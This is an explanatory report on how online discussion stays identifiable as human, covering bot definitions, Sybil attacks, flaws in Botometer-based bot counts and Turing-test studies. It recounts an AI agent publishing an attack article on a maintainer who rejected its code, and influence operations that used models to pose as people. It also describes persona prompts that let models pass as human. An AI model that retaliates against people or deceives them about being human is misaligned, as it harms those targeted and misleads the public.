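# Keeping human discussion identifiable when AI agents can pass as people

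## What does it mean to know that you are talking with people?

Much public discussion now happens in writing among strangers, on social media, in forums, under news articles, and in the online consultations that governments hold before they make a rule. Readers see a name, some text and perhaps a picture, and have mostly assumed that a person wrote the text. Programs have posted in these places for decades too, but readers could usually recognize them by their writing. Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it, can now hold a conversation, keep up a character and argue a case in prose that readers commonly take for a person's.

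Researchers, companies and governments have responded with detection software, hidden marks in machine-written text, proofs that an account holder is human, and rules about disclosure. How much any of these helps depends on what the reader wants to know. "Am I talking with people?" contains at least four questions, and much of the confusion about bots comes from answering one and assuming the answer covers the rest.

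### Four questions

1. Did a machine write this text?
2. Does software run this account?
3. Does each account stand for a different person?
4. Whose aims does the speaker serve?

Four fairly ordinary cases are enough to pull the answers apart.

| Case | Machine-written text? | Software runs the account? | One account per person? | Whose aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has a chatbot polish a post, then publishes it | Partly | No | Yes | The author's own |
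| A weather service's bot posts storm warnings under a "bot" label | Yes, from a template | Yes | It claims to be no person | The weather service's |
| One person types comments from fifty accounts | No | No | No | One person's, in fifty voices |
| An AI agent says that it is an AI but hides its client | Yes | Yes | It claims to be no person | Unknown to the reader |

When someone drafts a comment in a second language and has a chatbot fix the grammar, a machine has written some of the words, but the opinion is still the author's, and the author is still responsible for it. LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, based a policy (since updated) on that responsibility. Established users could use AI as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value of their own and vouched for everything in the result. First-time writers could not submit any AI text, presumably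 because moderators had no track record for judging whether to trust a newcomer's word.

Text written by people can also come from accounts that no person runs. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, imagine an army of AI-run accounts that only repost what real people wrote, choosing the posts that suit an agenda. Even a perfect test for machine-written text would not detect these accounts. Many older bots worked in roughly this way. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, they typically ran on scripts that posted ready-made messages or copied other users, so the software was posting words that a person had written.

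A *social bot* is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines bots by automation alone because automation is an objective criterion, whereas people disagree about whether an account is malicious or how human it seems. Under this definition, calling an account a bot does not imply that it is malicious. The US National Weather Service, for example, used automated posts on Twitter for advisories, watches and warnings, and its followers wanted those posts to be automated. When Twitter planned to limit such posts, the agency warned that people might miss urgent information (CBS, *Will the National Weather Service lose the ability to auto-publish some tweets?*, 2023).

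The phrase "in part" is harder to apply. Earlier researchers had defined a "cyborg" as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", but Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes one. A person who schedules a week of posts in advance might qualify, and so might a broadcaster that only occasionally supervises its automated feed. In the 2017 British general election, some people volunteered to let software run their real profiles for political purposes. Each of those accounts still represented a different real person.

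People also see bots where there are none. American and British commentators used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably for the output of the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg that allegedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers writing under invented names. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) studies "botting" on the forum site Reddit. Botting is repetitive posting that people may do by hand, with some software help, or automatically, so repetition alone is weak evidence of automation. An account can also change hands. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) describes an account that hackers seize for a "bot army", whose controllers then rent it out for advertising one week and disinformation the next. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, the popular statistic that bots produce more than half of web traffic reflects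 crawlers, programs that index pages for search engines and similar services and never talk to anyone.

The social bots that matter most from here on are controlled by *language agents*, which are programs built on large language models that read, plan, post and reply with little or no human direction. Unlike a script, which repeats what its author typed into it, a language agent can read a thread and decide when to join in. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, found a commercial influence operation that used Claude in this way. The model wrote posts and, working from a set of political personas, decided when each bot account would comment on, like or re-share real users' posts.

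**The number of people.** A *sockpuppet* is an account that pretends to belong to a person who does not exist or who is not its operator. It needs no software. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) searched for accounts run by the same person in the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN, Breitbart and NPR, with about 2.9 million users in all. They looked for accounts that had posted from the same internet address within 15 minutes of each other in at least three of the same discussions. They found 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups, mostly pairs. The criteria were deliberately strict, so the true number was probably higher.

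Kumar and colleagues used "sockpuppet" more broadly than the definition above, for any account whose owner has another one. Their results show why pretending to be different people should be treated separately. Some owners gave their accounts similar names and did not try to hide the connection. One account supported the other in arguments in 30% of pairs and attacked it in 10%. The supporting accounts were more likely to pose as different people, but the attacking accounts were not. This fits the idea that people disguise themselves mainly when they want agreement to look wider than it is.

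When someone does this on a larger scale, making a few actors look like many independent people to fake grassroots support, the practice is called *astroturfing*. Computer scientists use a more general term, *Sybil attack*, for an attempt to gain influence over a system by controlling many identities that the system counts as separate. The idea comes from computer networks with no central operator, which protect themselves against a faulty or hostile member by spreading a task over several members. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur observed that this protection fails if one machine can present itself as many, and showed that without some central authority to vouch for identities, such an attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have equal resources. Online polls and comment sections that rank posts by votes have the same weakness, because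 they count accounts, which may not belong to separate people.

**The aims.** Even a real person with a single account may be speaking for somebody else. OpenAI (2026) banned a group of ChatGPT users who posed as Americans from various backgrounds and wrote posts for American debates about AI. They were probably staff of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. A reader told only which sentences were machine-written would still not have known about the client, which was the more important fact.

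An agent can be open about being a machine and still mislead people about who is behind it. Adler and colleagues describe AI agents that do this by claiming to act for a user who does not exist. In a related case in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account that was plainly an AI agent. The agent responded by publishing an article that attacked him for "prejudice", as Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with a machine, but not who had set it going or what they wanted. Nobody had claimed responsibility when The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

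### Three numbers for judging a detector

Developers of software that answers the first two questions have to report how often it is right, and a single accuracy figure leaves out too much. The *detection rate* is the share of bots, or of AI-written texts, that the detector catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of people, or of human-written texts, that it wrongly flags. The *base rate* is the share of bots, or of AI-written texts, among all the accounts or texts being checked, and it strongly affects how much a flag should be trusted.

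Improving one of the first two numbers tends to worsen the other. Kumar and colleagues noted that looser criteria might have caught more sockpuppets but also produced more false positives. In a political discussion, people who are wrongly flagged lose their say. Such mistakes are also convenient for anyone who wants to silence an opponent. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that by 2018 governments were already labelling dissidents "bots" or "trolls", and that Vietnam's government was pressing Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had voiced anti-government views.

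### What has changed

People have always lied about who they are online. Adler and colleagues identify two trends in AI that could make this deception much more effective.

The first is indistinguishability. Models can write like people. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a suitably instructed GPT-4.5 side by side, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. AI also produces faces, voices and video of people who do not exist. It can browse websites as a person would and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. Suspicious readers and platforms could once use each of these to check whether someone was human.

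The second is falling cost. Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that some claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy were a real limit for a long time, because somebody had to write for every persona and remember what it had said. The accounts themselves are cheap. Platforms try to check that a user is human by sending a code to a phone number, but a grey market sells access to these codes. In the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one verification cost on average $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, against $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face photo ID rules. At that price, verifying fifty American accounts would cost $13. The actual cost is higher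 because some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another.

The expensive part of running fifty accounts was making them sound like fifty people, and language models now do that work. Models of a given ability have also quickly become cheaper. Adler and colleagues note that even relatively cheap models in 2024 outperformed the leading models of 2022. Some capable models are *open-weight models*, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run them without the maker's controls. OpenAI and Anthropic could uncover the operations described above because the operators were using the companies' services. When operators run a model on their own computers, no company can notice the operation or close an account.

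It is less certain how far deceivers have already taken this. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that one adversary could run thousands of AI personas that remember their histories, coordinate with each other and adapt to the replies they get. As of October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) judges that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown fully autonomous networks of this kind to be in wide use. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the most effective operations are the least likely to leave proof.

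### Three families of response

Conventional bot detection uses an account's posts and activity to guess whether it is a bot, without needing anyone's cooperation. As this gets harder, attention has moved to measures that do need cooperation, which fall into three groups depending on who has to cooperate.

One approach is for the company that provides a model to add a *text watermark* to its output, a hidden statistical pattern that software with the right key can later recognise. A watermark helps answer the first question, whether a machine wrote the text, but it doesn't show how many accounts one operator holds.

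Another approach is to certify the person. People prove once, to an issuer they trust, that they are human, and receive a *personhood credential*, which lets them show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Because each issuer gives a person only one credential, it is mainly evidence of how many different people are taking part. It is weaker evidence of who is typing because, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a certified person can still hand the account over to an AI.

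The third is to regulate the place where people and machines meet, through a platform's own rules or through law. Such rules can in principle address all four questions, including the last, by requiring speakers to disclose whom they work for, but they depend on someone finding those who break them. X's *About automated account labels* requires automated accounts to display a label and stay connected to a human-run account. This works well for a bot that warns of disasters, but less well for one whose operator means to deceive.

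Platforms can combine the families. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit decided in March 2026 to put an "[App]" label on the profiles of accounts that use automation and to ask for proof of humanity in some cases. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying the aim was to confirm that "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is".

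## How well did bot detection work before language models?

Research on social bots dates back to about 2010, and most of it concerned Twitter, which let outsiders download posts and account details for free. In *Social Bots* (2023), Yang, Varol and colleagues counted more than 200 publications on the subject from 2020 alone. Many of the studies that measured bots in political debates relied on one tool, Botometer, which a group at Indiana University released in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Anyone with a Twitter account could type in a username and get a score for how bot-like that user was. Researchers used these scores to report how many bots were taking part in discussions of elections and vaccines. The scores were much less reliable than the published accuracy figures suggested.

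### How Botometer scored an account

Botometer worked from public data. As Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) explain in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, the software collected up to 200 of an account's latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. From these it calculated 1,150 features, which are numbers describing the account, in six groups:

- **Profile:** the account's age, the number of digits in its name, whether it still had the default picture.
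- **Timing:** how often it tweeted, and the gaps between tweets.
- **Content:** the length of its tweets and their mix of verbs, nouns and other parts of speech.
- **Mood:** how happy or agitated the wording was, judged partly from lists of rated words.
- **Network:** who retweeted and mentioned whom, and which hashtags appeared together.
- **Contacts:** facts about the accounts it dealt with, such as their ages and follower counts.

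A classifier called a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then combined the features. The developers trained it on thousands of accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" to find which patterns of features separated the two groups. Each tree applied a series of yes/no tests (for example, whether the account was less than two months old) and then classified the account as a bot or a human. The trees differed because each learned from a different random part of the data. The score was the fraction of trees that classified the account as a bot, so 62 trees out of 100 gave a score of 0.62.

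Yang and colleagues, several of whom built the tool, found that people very often misread this number, taking 0.62 to mean a 62% chance that the account was a bot. The number is a share of votes, not a probability, and the forest was trained on a set of accounts that was about half bots. The developers later switched to a scale from zero to five to discourage this misreading.

Anyone who wanted to count bots also had to choose the score above which an account counted as a bot. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) notes that published studies used very different thresholds. The Pew Research Center used 0.43, while Keller and Klinger used 0.76 in their study of the followers of German political parties. *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists by Botometer's developers, gives an example in which thresholds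 of 0.5 and 0.7 lead to opposite conclusions.

### High marks, then lower ones

Developers usually reported accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, reported 0.95 for the original tool, which they had trained and tested on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts from an earlier study. Researchers in that study had caught the bots with decoy accounts that attracted spammers. Because the data was already several years old, Davis and colleagues warned that the figure probably overestimated the tool's accuracy by then.

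Varol and colleagues drew 3,000 accounts from Twitter's active English-language users, spread evenly over the range of bot scores, and had people label them by looking at the profiles. On these accounts, the original classifier's AUC fell to 0.85. The old spam bots had mostly scored around 0.9, but the newer bots clustered around 0.6, where people and bots were hardest to tell apart. Adding the new labels to the training data brought the AUC back up to 0.94. Later versions were also retrained with added examples, and *Botometer 101* reports an AUC of 0.99 for version 4.

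The labels were unreliable. When two annotators judged whether the same account was a bot, they agreed 75% of the time on average. A classifier trained on such labels learns to reproduce the annotators' judgments, including their mistakes.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then ran an outside test of Botometer version 3 on 4,134 accounts from five datasets in two languages. They deliberately chose mostly easy cases. The people were members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and the bots were largely accounts that openly described themselves as bots. Botometer had been partly trained on the fifth dataset, which Varol and colleagues had labelled. The overall AUC was 0.85, with a higher score for separating American politicians from bots (0.93) than for separating German politicians from German bots (0.76).

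They also scored every account daily for three months in 2019. At a threshold of 0.76, 27% of the bots in their main list scored both above and below it during that time, so whether a study counted such an account as a bot could depend on the day. People's scores were steadier, with only 0.6% of the American politicians and 7.4% of the German ones crossing the threshold. Botometer judged accounts by their recent activity, so a score could change when an account became busier or quieter, even if the same person or program still ran it.

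### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's AUC does not depend on the proportion of accounts that are bots, but the probability that a flagged account is a bot does. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of which are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the humans. It would flag 9,000 bots and 49,500 humans, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

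| | Accounts | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| People | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

Of the 58,500 flags, 9,000 (about 15%) are correct. Someone who counted flags would report that 5.85% of accounts were bots, nearly six times the true share. If the platform had no bots, they would still report 5%.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured the trade-off between wrongly flagged people and missed bots by resampling the accounts in their dataset so that 15% were bots, the share researchers commonly assumed for Twitter. At the strict threshold of 0.76, 59% of the accounts Botometer flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When they used only the German politicians and the self-declared bots, which a person could have told apart at a glance, 24% of the accounts it flagged were bots, and it missed about 90% of the bots.

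### How many Twitter accounts were bots?

The most familiar estimate, from Varol and colleagues, is that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. They scored about 14 million accounts that tweeted in English and had posted at least 90 times in three months, so the estimate leaves out quieter users and other languages. The 9% figure came from a classifier trained only on the old spam bots, and the 15% figure came from one trained only on the newly labelled accounts.

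Varol and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% and a miss rate of 11% on their labelled accounts. Taken at face value, these rates would make their estimate of the share of bots unusable, because a detector that wrongly flags 15% of people would label 15% of accounts as bots on a platform with none. The error rate for ordinary users was probably lower, because the labelled sample was spread evenly over the bot scores and so contained far more borderline accounts than Twitter did. When Varol and colleagues reweighted the results of their original classifier to match the real mix of scores, it labelled 86% of accounts correctly. The remaining 14% error was still about as large as the share of bots they were trying to estimate.

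If both error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them:

true share of bots = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

The next table applies this to the two ends of the estimate, assuming a detection rate of 89%. The two classifiers had different error rates, so its figures are illustrations, not corrected estimates.

| If the false positive rate was | 9% flagged would mean | 15% flagged would mean |
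|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% bots | 15.9% bots |
| 5% | 4.8% bots | 11.9% bots |
| 9% | No bots | 7.5% bots |
| 15% | Impossible: too few flags | No bots |

Estimates of the share of accounts that were bots therefore depended almost entirely on the false positive rate among ordinary users, which nobody outside Twitter knew well. But Varol and colleagues pointed out that even 15% could be too low, because their annotators might have mistaken sophisticated bots for people.

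Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, identified a deeper problem, which is that the method is circular. An error-minimizing classifier should label an account with features *x* a bot only if

p(bot) × p(*x* | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(*x* | human)

Here p(bot) is the base rate, and the other two terms are how often bots have those features and how often people do. The rarer bots are, the stronger the evidence should be before an account is called a bot. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to assuming a base rate, which is what the researcher set out to measure. Researchers who expect many bots will tend to pick a low threshold and find many. Botometer's developers later added a second score that was meant to be a real probability, and they calculated it by assuming that 15% of accounts were bots, a figure taken from the 2017 estimate.

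This circularity matters because bots' and people's scores overlapped a good deal. Two other well-known figures, both based on Botometer, have the same weakness. Bessi and Ferrara estimated that bots posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, and Pew estimated that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. The figures could be roughly right, but there is no good way to tell without checking the flagged accounts.

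### Looking at the accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil did this check on two published studies. In one, Keller and Klinger had reported that bots made up 9.9% of the followers of German parties during the 2017 election campaign. Keller and Klinger did not share their list of accounts, so Gallwitz and Kreil collected the parties' followers again in May 2019. Using the same bot-score threshold of 0.76, they found that 51.8% of the accounts counted as bots. They inspected the tweets, timing, apps and conversations of every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which seemed to be enough to give a new account a score near the maximum. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

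The other study, by Dunn and colleagues, examined whether bots spread criticism of vaccines and concluded that their role was limited. Dunn and colleagues did share their list of 197,971 flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of them, 11 of which no longer existed. They found that 116 of the remaining 121 were run by people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors, nurses and health researchers posting under their real names. At least two were on the list because they had retweeted a post that contained the word "vaccinations" but was an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog.

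The other five accounts were automated but harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. Gallwitz and Kreil did not call them social bots, because they reserve that term for accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. This report counts any automated account as a bot, so 5 of the 121 flags were right, or about 4%. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, the figure would be only 12%.

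Two other research teams had checked Botometer's flags in their own data and found similar results. In a study of tweets about masks, Botometer flagged 29 of 500 users, but the researchers found that none of the 500 was a bot. In a study of attitudes to vaccines, one of 68 flagged accounts was automated. Either a low share of bots in the data or a classifier that mistakes inactive users for bots would produce this pattern. Botometer also missed real bots. In 2019 it rated as human 61% of the self-declared bots listed by the website Botwiki.

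### Why the benchmarks had looked so easy

Detectors scored well in the laboratory but badly on these lists. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) traced much of the gap to how researchers had gathered their test data. They took widely used collections of labelled accounts and replaced the complex detectors with simple decision trees, which classified each account using at most four yes/no questions. On all but one of the collections where they could compare results, the trees came within ten percentage points of the best published accuracy.

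For one of the most popular collections, a single question, such as whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", was enough to reach 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which software had found people tweeting about earthquakes and sent them a question. Those who answered were confirmed as human. The word therefore identified accounts from that project, but it is useless for recognizing people in general. In another collection, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, within five points of the best detector. That collection had been built starting from well-known verified users, and every verified account was automatically labelled as human.

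Hays and colleagues used these rules to show that a complex detector could score highly by learning how someone had collected the data; they did not propose them as detectors. A detector that had learned this should be less accurate on data that someone else had collected. To test this, they trained random forests on all the collections but one and tested them on the one left out. In most cases the forests did little better than guessing, and the exceptions shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The forests were much simpler than Botometer, using only a few basic counts such as followers and tweets. But the results were similar when Hays and colleagues compared pairs of collections using every feature that the two had in common.

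### The defenders' reply

Cresci and colleagues, including two of Botometer's developers, answered both critiques. They agree that bot detection is far from solved, and they cite warnings about its limits going back to 2013, several of which they wrote themselves. But they reject the conclusion that the whole field is worthless.

Some of their objections to Gallwitz and Kreil are fair. The attempt to repeat the German study used a different version of Botometer on a different set of followers, so the jump from 9.9% to 51.8% does not prove that the original figure was wrong. Gallwitz and Kreil also published no rules for deciding what counted as a bot, and they treated accounts that automatically copied posts from other apps as human, whereas Botometer's developers count partly automated accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight such German accounts, and counting all of them would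 raise the result from none in 109 to 8, or 7%, which is still very poor.

Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged accounts. This objection is weaker, because the precision of a sample depends mostly on how many accounts are in it and hardly at all on how many it was drawn from. If the 109 inspected accounts were as representative as a random sample, finding no bots among them would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of the flagged accounts were bots by Gallwitz and Kreil's definition.

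The argument about politicians is more evenly balanced. In April 2018, Botometer rated 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots, a result critics often cite. Cresci and colleagues reply that staff usually run such accounts with dedicated software, so the accounts are a poor test of a general detector. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser inspected the 27 politicians' accounts that scored above 0.76 in their own test and found automation that might explain the score in only one. Most of the others had been inactive.

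The defenders object that Hays and colleagues' tiny decision trees had an unfair advantage because they used the same features that people had used to select the data. This is true, but it is also what Hays and colleagues were trying to demonstrate. The defenders also argue that nobody could build an unbiased collection, because bots come in groups made by one operator for one purpose, so they resemble each other, and the operators of undiscovered groups are trying to stay hidden. This seems right, and it means the bias was not due to carelessness by the people who built the datasets. It also means that a high benchmark score can never show how well a detector finds kinds of bots that nobody has caught yet.

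Their best point is that both critiques tested only detectors that learn from labelled examples and judge one account at a time. Other methods measure how similar accounts are to each other, for instance in what they retweet and when, and pick out clusters that are too alike to be a coincidence. An account that seems normal alone can stand out when fifty others do the same things within seconds of it. Cresci and colleagues list cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified, either after the researchers reported them or independently. These matches are better evidence than a benchmark score because the platforms could check with data that the researchers did not have. However, they do not show how many innocent accounts the same methods would flag, and people who genuinely campaign together can look coordinated too.

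Gallwitz and Kreil went too far when they wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. The collections that Hays and colleagues examine include spam accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014. But the main criticism still holds despite the reply. A count of accounts above a Botometer threshold is poor evidence of how many bots took part in a discussion if nobody has checked the accounts by hand, and a single account's score is poor evidence that the account is a bot. Both sides recommend checking a sample of the flagged accounts. Findings about a particular network, where researchers can name the accounts and show what they did together, are much better supported.

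### What only the platforms could see

Independent researchers also had only a fraction of the evidence that platforms had. Platforms keep unpublished records, such as the internet addresses an account logs in from and the phone number or email address used to open it. Kumar and colleagues needed such records to find sockpuppets in news comment sections. Outsiders had to infer the same information from public behaviour, and even public data could be slow to collect. When BotOrNot opened to automated queries, Twitter allowed 180 requests every 15 minutes. At one request per account, checking a million accounts would have taken 58 days. Collecting the links between accounts took even longer, so many detectors did not use them. Facebook shared so little about individual accounts that studying bots there was very hard.

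Platforms kept their methods secret and had a financial interest in the bot counts they reported. In 2014 Twitter told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that between 5% and 8.5% of its users were bots. During Elon Musk's negotiations to buy the company in 2022, Twitter said bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from, and Musk said the share was much higher. These figures all cover different populations from the 9–15% estimate, so they neither confirm nor refute it. Cresci and colleagues still list that estimate among the findings that have held up over time, citing statements by platforms.

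Researchers then lost most of their access to platform data. *THIS Was Twitter, and Now You Can Study it Too* (2025) recounts that Twitter's new management sharply restricted access in March 2023. Yang and colleagues report that the end of free access led researchers to cancel or suspend many projects, including studies of spam and bots. Reddit also restricted free access, and Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. The restrictions did little to stop bot operators, who could run accounts directly with cheap disposable phones.

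The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, and TikTok, Meta and Google have set up programmes for this. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cresci and colleagues found these programmes much more limited than the access researchers had before, with strict and opaque procedures for deciding who can use them.

Botometer stopped working as a live detector. The version released in June 2024 is an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the notes for OSoMe's *botometer*, the software package maintained by the Indiana group. The archive has no scores for accounts opened since June 2023, which include most of those that language agents might be running. The catalogue entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* says users can calculate a new score only by supplying the data themselves.

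## Can people tell an AI from a person in conversation?

Readers who cannot rely on a detector have to judge from the writing whether a person wrote it. Researchers usually measure this ability with versions of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. People still disagree about whether a machine that passes is intelligent, but a pass does mean that people failed to recognise it as a machine.

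In the three-party version of the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two "witnesses" at the same time, one a person and the other a machine. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator must then say which one is. Many experiments use a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and judges it "human" or "machine". Two-party results are harder to interpret because a trusting interrogator may call every partner human. In the three-party version, the interrogator can compare the witnesses directly and knows that exactly one is a machine, so guessing gives the right answer half the time.

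### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The GPT-4.5 experiment mentioned earlier comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Interrogators saw both conversations side by side in an interface like a messaging app and had up to five minutes to decide. The median game had eight messages, so most interrogators decided from very little text.

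The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human across 1,023 games. The "persona" was a set of instructions telling the model what sort of person to pretend to be.

| AI witness | Persona? | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
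| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators guessing at random would have chosen ELIZA as the human in half its games. Some chose it because it was so unlike a modern assistant, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

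Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation should be picked only half the time. They evidently noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AIs behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The human witnesses had no character to play, and they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 with one.

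Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with 205 new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMA in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, but even with the extra time, interrogators still did no better than chance against either language model.

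### What the persona prompt does

All the language models were told that they were in a Turing test and that their goal was to convince the interrogator that they were human. They were also given recent news and practical details that a real participant would know, such as the students' course offerings. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This addition alone raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%.

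By default, chat models tend to write the long, tidy, agreeable answers that people associate with AI. A persona can make them brief, careless or ignorant instead. Ignorance seems to matter a good deal, because interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something. To pass as a person, a model that can answer nearly any question has to leave some unanswered.

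The persona also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-4o's 21% was far below GPT-4.5's score, but GPT-4o never had a persona in this experiment. In an earlier two-party test by Jones, Bergen and others, judges took GPT-4o with a persona prompt for human 77% of the time. Jones and Bergen picked their persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so the 73% is best read as what an operator can achieve with some effort. It is weak evidence of how often an AI would pass as human if nobody had told it to pose as a person.

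Writing a prompt that makes a model seem human may not require much skill. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear humanlike but seemed less able to work out how to do so on their own. A later experiment suggests that they can work it out if someone asks. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their planned Turing test to a model and had it write the prompt. The model's prompt described a casual Finn aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details and sometimes leaves sentences unfinished. They used this prompt with GPT-5.2 in 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes.

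Of 36 Finnish judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected them to do better than American judges, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. With so few judges, and leaving out the undecided ones, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, so the result rules out very good detection but not a modest ability. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it, which removed one possible clue.

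### What judges look for

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but those in Jones and Bergen's study mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed, and many said they simply had a feeling.

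Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models have read so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may already have been better judges.

Colloquial language often misled the Finnish judges. In 23 of their judgments they explicitly cited it as a sign of a human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In earlier imitation games, in which people pretended to belong to a group they were not part of, language had been the most reliable way to identify the pretenders. Many judges apparently still expected AI to write formally.

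People can fail to recognise AI text either because it contains no trace of its origin or because they miss the traces it contains. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected written answers to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding, then showed 3,824 human judges one human answer and one AI answer to the same story. They measured how well the judges told the two apart using *d′* ("d-prime"), a score on which 0 means guessing.

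| Judges' task | Against GPT-4 | Against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Find the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

A *d′* of 0.27 means being right about 55% to 58% of the time, depending on how the scale is defined. The difference between the two tasks' results is odd, because finding one answer also identifies the other. People seem to have a clearer idea of what AI writing looks like than of what human writing looks like.

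A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typos could still separate human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. Judges had noticed that GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. With GPT-5 that difference had mostly disappeared, and judges made little use of the remaining clues. This test used written answers, so it doesn't show that the same clues survive in a chat with a persona-prompted model, though researchers have begun testing software judges on Jones and Bergen's transcripts, as in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026).

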